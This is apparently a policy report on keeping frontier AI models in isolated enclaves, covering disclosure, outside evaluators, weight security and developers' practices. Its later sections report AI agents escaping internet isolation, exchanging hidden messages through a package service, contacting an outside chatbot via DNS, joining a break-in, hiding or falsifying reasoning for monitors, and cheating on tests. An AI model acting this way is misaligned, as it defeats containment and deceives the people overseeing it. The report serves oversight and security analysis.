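| Abilities | Scores on a few tests, and the distance from the best public model | Full results on hacking, biology and AI research | The training methods behind the scores |
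| Use | The kinds of work the model does, and how long it runs without supervision | Its share of the company's computing, and its exact role in training the next model | The accounts and programs that can reach the weights |
| Safeguards | The types of monitoring, and the uses the company forbids | The results of attempts to fool the monitors | Blind spots and flaws the company hasn't fixed |
| People | Roughly how many have access | How the company vets them, and how many have each level of access | Custodians' names and shifts |
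| Site | The security level it claims, and how many days it would take to send out the weights | Inspection reports | Building plans and procedures for encryption keys |

Some facts belong in the middle column for reasons unrelated to theft. If a company announced that it had moved half its chips to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues also cite METR's worry that a duty to publish bad news could discourage companies from looking for it, which is an argument for giving some findings to a regulator in confidence. The model might also read what a company publishes, so Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider what a misbehaving AI could learn from a report about how they monitor it.

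The limit on outgoing data is one of the safest details to publish, because hardware can enforce it even if a thief knows the number. A company that didn't want to reveal its model's size could publish only the number of days it would take to copy the model out at that limit. The limit wouldn't hinder disclosure. A 500-page report at 3,000 characters a page takes up 1.5 MB, or 0.15 per cent of a 1 GB daily allowance.

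METR's point that openness can attract thieves also applies to published scores. But a country capable of a top-priority operation has probably guessed that the leading companies hold better models than they sell, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be fairly strong evidence of that. Confidential reports could be stolen from the regulator. A foreign agency might find it easier to break into a state government office than into an SL5 site, and the office would hold reports from several companies. Sending the regulator only summaries would limit what the agency could steal, but it would also limit what the regulator can check.

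#### Who checks the report?

Readers also need a reason to believe what a company publishes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that companies often redact their safety frameworks. New York requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later find out whether a company had hidden a danger or just a trade secret, but perhaps too late to act on it.

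Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the problem in a September essay that Ball quotes. He wrote that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants legislation to include such evaluators and that Anthropic has begun working with some.

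Experience so far suggests that access is more useful than another report. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

An enclave could admit a few embedded evaluators more easily than thousands of outside researchers, and their written findings would be small enough to meet its limits on outgoing data. The evaluators would have to pass the same vetting as the staff, and somebody would have to check their reports for secrets. If only the company checked the reports, it could still choose what to omit. A government agency could settle disputes over redactions if it had people who understood the technology.

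The federal government could do more of this work. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes regular, confidential reports to the government on internal models and the automation of AI research. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers publish their findings on catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with the power to act on them. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. That should allow the California and New York rules on internal use to remain in force.

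#### Release as a condition of research

Patel would require much more than disclosure. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require the company to offer the model to the public throughout that period, for at least 90 days. The company could add filters, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only after Fable had been on sale for at least 90 days.

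He argues that a model too poorly controlled to release to the public is also too poorly controlled to build its successor. This is persuasive about monitoring, since a company that can't catch its model helping a customer build a weapon may also miss the model tampering with its successor's training data. It is less persuasive about misuse, because a model could be safe with 500 vetted researchers and still dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom would spend weeks looking for a way around its filters.

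Patel's rule would also make the usual enclave impossible, because the weights would have to sit on public servers. In the earlier mass-market example, a thief needed only two days to copy the weights, and Patel would require the company to keep such a service running for 90 days.

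## What developers have actually done

No AI developer is publicly known to run a sealed enclave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use models they don't offer to the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI also vet the users of some models they do offer. None of the three has announced that it keeps its strongest model's weights at a few isolated sites, with security meant to stop a state's top-priority attempt to steal them.

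### Eight cases

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview came closest to the proposal. From April to June 2026, the company withheld the model from the public, let selected partners use it to defend software, and sold everyone else its Opus models. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was the first safety document of its kind that Anthropic had published for a model it hadn't put on general sale. But the model wasn't in a sealed enclave, because partners could reach it through three outside clouds.

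In June, Anthropic moved further from the sealed-enclave approach by putting Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic (2026) calls Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 "two configurations" of one model, so they count as one set of weights in this report.

Anthropic has withheld another model, Model 2, more completely. Its staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work, alongside Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3. He suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals, and that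 Fable's modest sales gave Anthropic less reason to release it. Heavy internal use and no sales would fit the SL5 Task Force's forecast, but Anthropic hasn't given the value of its research as the reason for withholding Model 2, or said where it keeps the weights.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Reuters, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

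OpenAI also has research models that it never meant to sell. One of them did most of the damage in July's break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began selling to everyone that month, so a withheld model isn't always bigger than the ones on sale.

Less is known about Google. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Google also sells Gemini 4, and the report doesn't show how much stronger the internal version is.

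Safe Superintelligence went furthest, in principle, in withholding its models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two others in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it had done so. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change if the work took too long, and that there was value in people seeing powerful AI in use. The company had no product on sale at that point. It never fitted the enclave proposal well, because it had no weaker model to pay for the research.

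| Case | Withheld from the public? | Users gated? | Weights confined to few sites? | State-grade protection claimed? | Weaker model sold instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | No, available through three outside clouds | No | Yes, the Opus models |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No | No, also sold through other companies' platforms | No | Only for requests that trigger its filters |
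| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | No, same weights as Fable 5 | No | No, the public gets the same model with filters |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No | Yes, Fable 5 and the Opus models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, GPT-6 Astra at first |
| OpenAI's research models | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, its GPT models |
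| Google's internal Gemini 4 | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Gemini 4 is on sale, but the difference is not disclosed |
| Safe Superintelligence, as of November 2025 | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |

For Anthropic, "No" under state-grade protection means that its published policy doesn't claim to provide it. A company could have stronger defences than it discloses, and would have some reason to keep them secret. Still, an enclave on the scale the Task Force describes would need its own buildings, specially designed chips and hundreds of heavily vetted staff, all of which would be hard to hide for long.

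### What companies promise about their weights

Most leading developers have a written policy on protecting weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' safety policies and found provisions on weight security in all but the one from Naver, a Korean internet company. Some of the promises are much more specific than others. The table covers the three companies with the best-known models.

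| Company and date of policy | Promise on weights | Attackers it has in mind | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, and research stronger ones | Non-state attackers for ASL-3; the best-resourced attackers for the research | Covered, mainly through published risk reports |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Encrypt unreleased weights, monitor and log access, and require approval from several people | None named | Unreleased weights covered; risk assessments cover internal use only "in some cases" |
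| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Raise security as models gain abilities, from roughly SL2 to SL4 | From opportunistic professionals to the standard operations of leading state agencies | Covered if large-scale internal use could greatly speed up AI research |

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two aims, preventing dangerous misuse and stopping anyone from illicitly obtaining the weights. Under its policy at the time, the company judged ASL-3 security by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". Security could meet that standard and still leave the weights exposed to the intelligence services that most worry the enclave's supporters.

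Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. But Anthropic says of all its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An earlier version of the policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop to add protections while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

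The condition for that SL4 recommendation may be close to being met. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if progress doubles, AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which comes near the first criterion, though the estimate covers only well-defined tasks. Even if the condition is met, SL4 is one level below the SL5 enclave. But Anthropic's goal is more ambitious than the SL4 label implies, because it wants developers to show that theft wouldn't help even users backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe.

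Anthropic's plan for that stage includes "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had chosen two such projects and started work on them by April 2026. The company removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with every full-time employee. This makes it easier for staff to notice if the company falls behind, but it also gives a foreign intelligence agency many more people to approach than the enclave's strict division of jobs would.

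OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly describes how the company meets Californian and European law. Besides the measures in the table, OpenAI limits how often staff can query unreleased models, screens employees and contractors, and restricts outgoing connections by default. These controls are sensible, and an enclave would need most of them. But the framework doesn't specify an attacker or a RAND level, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI designed them to stop a criminal gang or a state.

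A second OpenAI policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is more relevant to models in development. It requires safeguards for a model that reaches "Critical", the most serious danger rating, while the company is still building it, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model this rating for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released the model that month.

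Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, goes further. It says Meta will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company can't reduce the risk. Meta's researchers would then have little use for the model, so this policy doesn't create an enclave either.

### Measures already in use

#### Upload limits and a delayed training run

Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which is one part of the enclave's design. It announced an early version of these controls when it introduced ASL-3 in May 2025.

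Anthropic hasn't published the limit. According to the earlier outside estimates for mass-market services, a simple cap would delay a thief by hours or days, though Anthropic could lengthen the delay by using compression or setting separate limits for different systems.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security, a spokesperson told Mills. The company didn't identify the model or say how long the delay lasted. "Security" could refer to defences against thieves, controls on the model, or both, so this is better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes delay training to improve protection than that it fears a particular attacker.

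#### Training without the internet

OpenAI has made larger changes, mostly because of what its own models did. During a test of hacking skills in July, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that they wrote files to an internal service that OpenAI used for importing software packages. Agents that should have been isolated from one another used those files to exchange messages, and they reached the internet through the same service.

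An enclave would be exposed to a similar attack because it also has to import software. July's break-in shows why the area that screens incoming data must also stop anything from getting back out.

In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company describes stopping much of its research computing after the break-in and then restarting jobs one by one under tighter controls. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Months of work followed. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and 日本時事新聞's account of it, OpenAI was training its frontier models with no internet connection, behind three layers of isolation:

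- a restricted environment that limits what each model can touch
- a virtual machine, which separates the job from the computer underneath
- a network boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet

Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these layers. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job and calls the security staff.

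The new controls had already failed once, on September 20, when an agent practising a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

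A strict limit on outgoing data would make a delay like that much less harmful. At 1 GB a day, about 104 MB could leave in two and a half hours, or 0.005 per cent of a 2 TB model. OpenAI restricts outgoing connections but has not published a comparable figure.

These changes also provide some of the first real evidence of how much isolation burdens research. OpenAI said in August that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it didn't say how long the delays were. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the monitored models' use of computing. If a company with a fixed supply of computing monitored all its research this way, it would have about 17 per cent less for the research itself, and progress would be roughly 8 per cent slower by Tadepalli's formula. An enclave full of automated researchers would need similar monitoring on top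 of its own rules about signed code and outgoing data.

#### Back on the internet for staff use

OpenAI stops isolating a model when its employees start using it for everyday work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk. It tests the model's behaviour first, adds the public version's filters on hacking and biological weapons, and monitors everything the model does.

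The SL5 draft, by contrast, would keep everyday internal use on the isolated network. The designs differ because OpenAI is trying to contain a model until it has evidence that the model behaves well, while an enclave has to protect the weights even after that, since a well-behaved model can still be stolen. OpenAI's ban on internet access during training probably makes theft harder too, but that protection weakens just as the model becomes useful to the company.

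### Staff debate keeping models in-house

On November 24, 2026, Axios published Mills' report on disagreements inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

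The main worry was control. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing by cheating. Researchers used to rely on a model's written reasoning to see what it was doing, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

One suggestion was for companies to keep their strongest models in-house and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics, similar to Anthropic's code-scanning service. This approach would withhold the models without requiring companies to move the weights anywhere safer.

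OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic had said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It added that its responsibility begins in training and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company promised to keep its best models in-house. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first, which is a reasonable worry given the sales at stake.

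Mills' sources were anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources' concerns are consistent with what OpenAI has published about its own incidents. They are also a reason not to keep a model in-house without sealing it off. If a model can deceive the people monitoring it, giving it access to the company's source code and its successor's training might be more dangerous than letting customers use a filtered version.

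### Why theft has been a smaller concern

Companies that withhold models mostly cite what a user might do with the model or what the model might do by itself. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it could find and exploit software flaws. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. It attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking skills. Neither company gave theft as the reason in any of these cases.

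The technology blog ai.rud.is (2026) observes that hacking caused more of the changes in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report than anything else, including some in the appendix on weight security, even though the company's policy has no chapter or formal threshold for hacking. One cause of the changes was a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed, carried out what the institute called "sustained, potentially harmful activity".

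Companies may understate their fear of theft in public. A company that announced it was hiding a model from a foreign state would be admitting that its ordinary security might fail and telling that state where to look. Even so, the companies' actions are consistent with their public explanations, since Anthropic put Mythos-level weights on public servers as soon as it had filters it trusted.

The simplest explanation is that withholding a model stops customers from misusing it but, as METR observed, leaves the risk of theft. A company can decide in a day not to release a model, and can easily change its mind. To protect the weights from theft by a state, it has to change its buildings, chips and hiring, which takes years.

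Companies can also see misuse and misbehaviour more clearly than the theft of weights. A test can show that a model writes working attacks, and OpenAI had logs of its agents breaking into another company. There is no comparable public evidence of weight theft. A company would probably also be blamed more for a widely reported attack that its product helped with than for a theft that mostly harmed other people.

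Companies worried about misbehaving models may still build some of what an enclave needs, because isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and close monitoring work against both human intruders and AI agents. Anthropic already treats the two problems together to some extent. Its April 2026 assessment of risks from misaligned models lists weight security and sandboxing among the measures that could block a model from causing harm.
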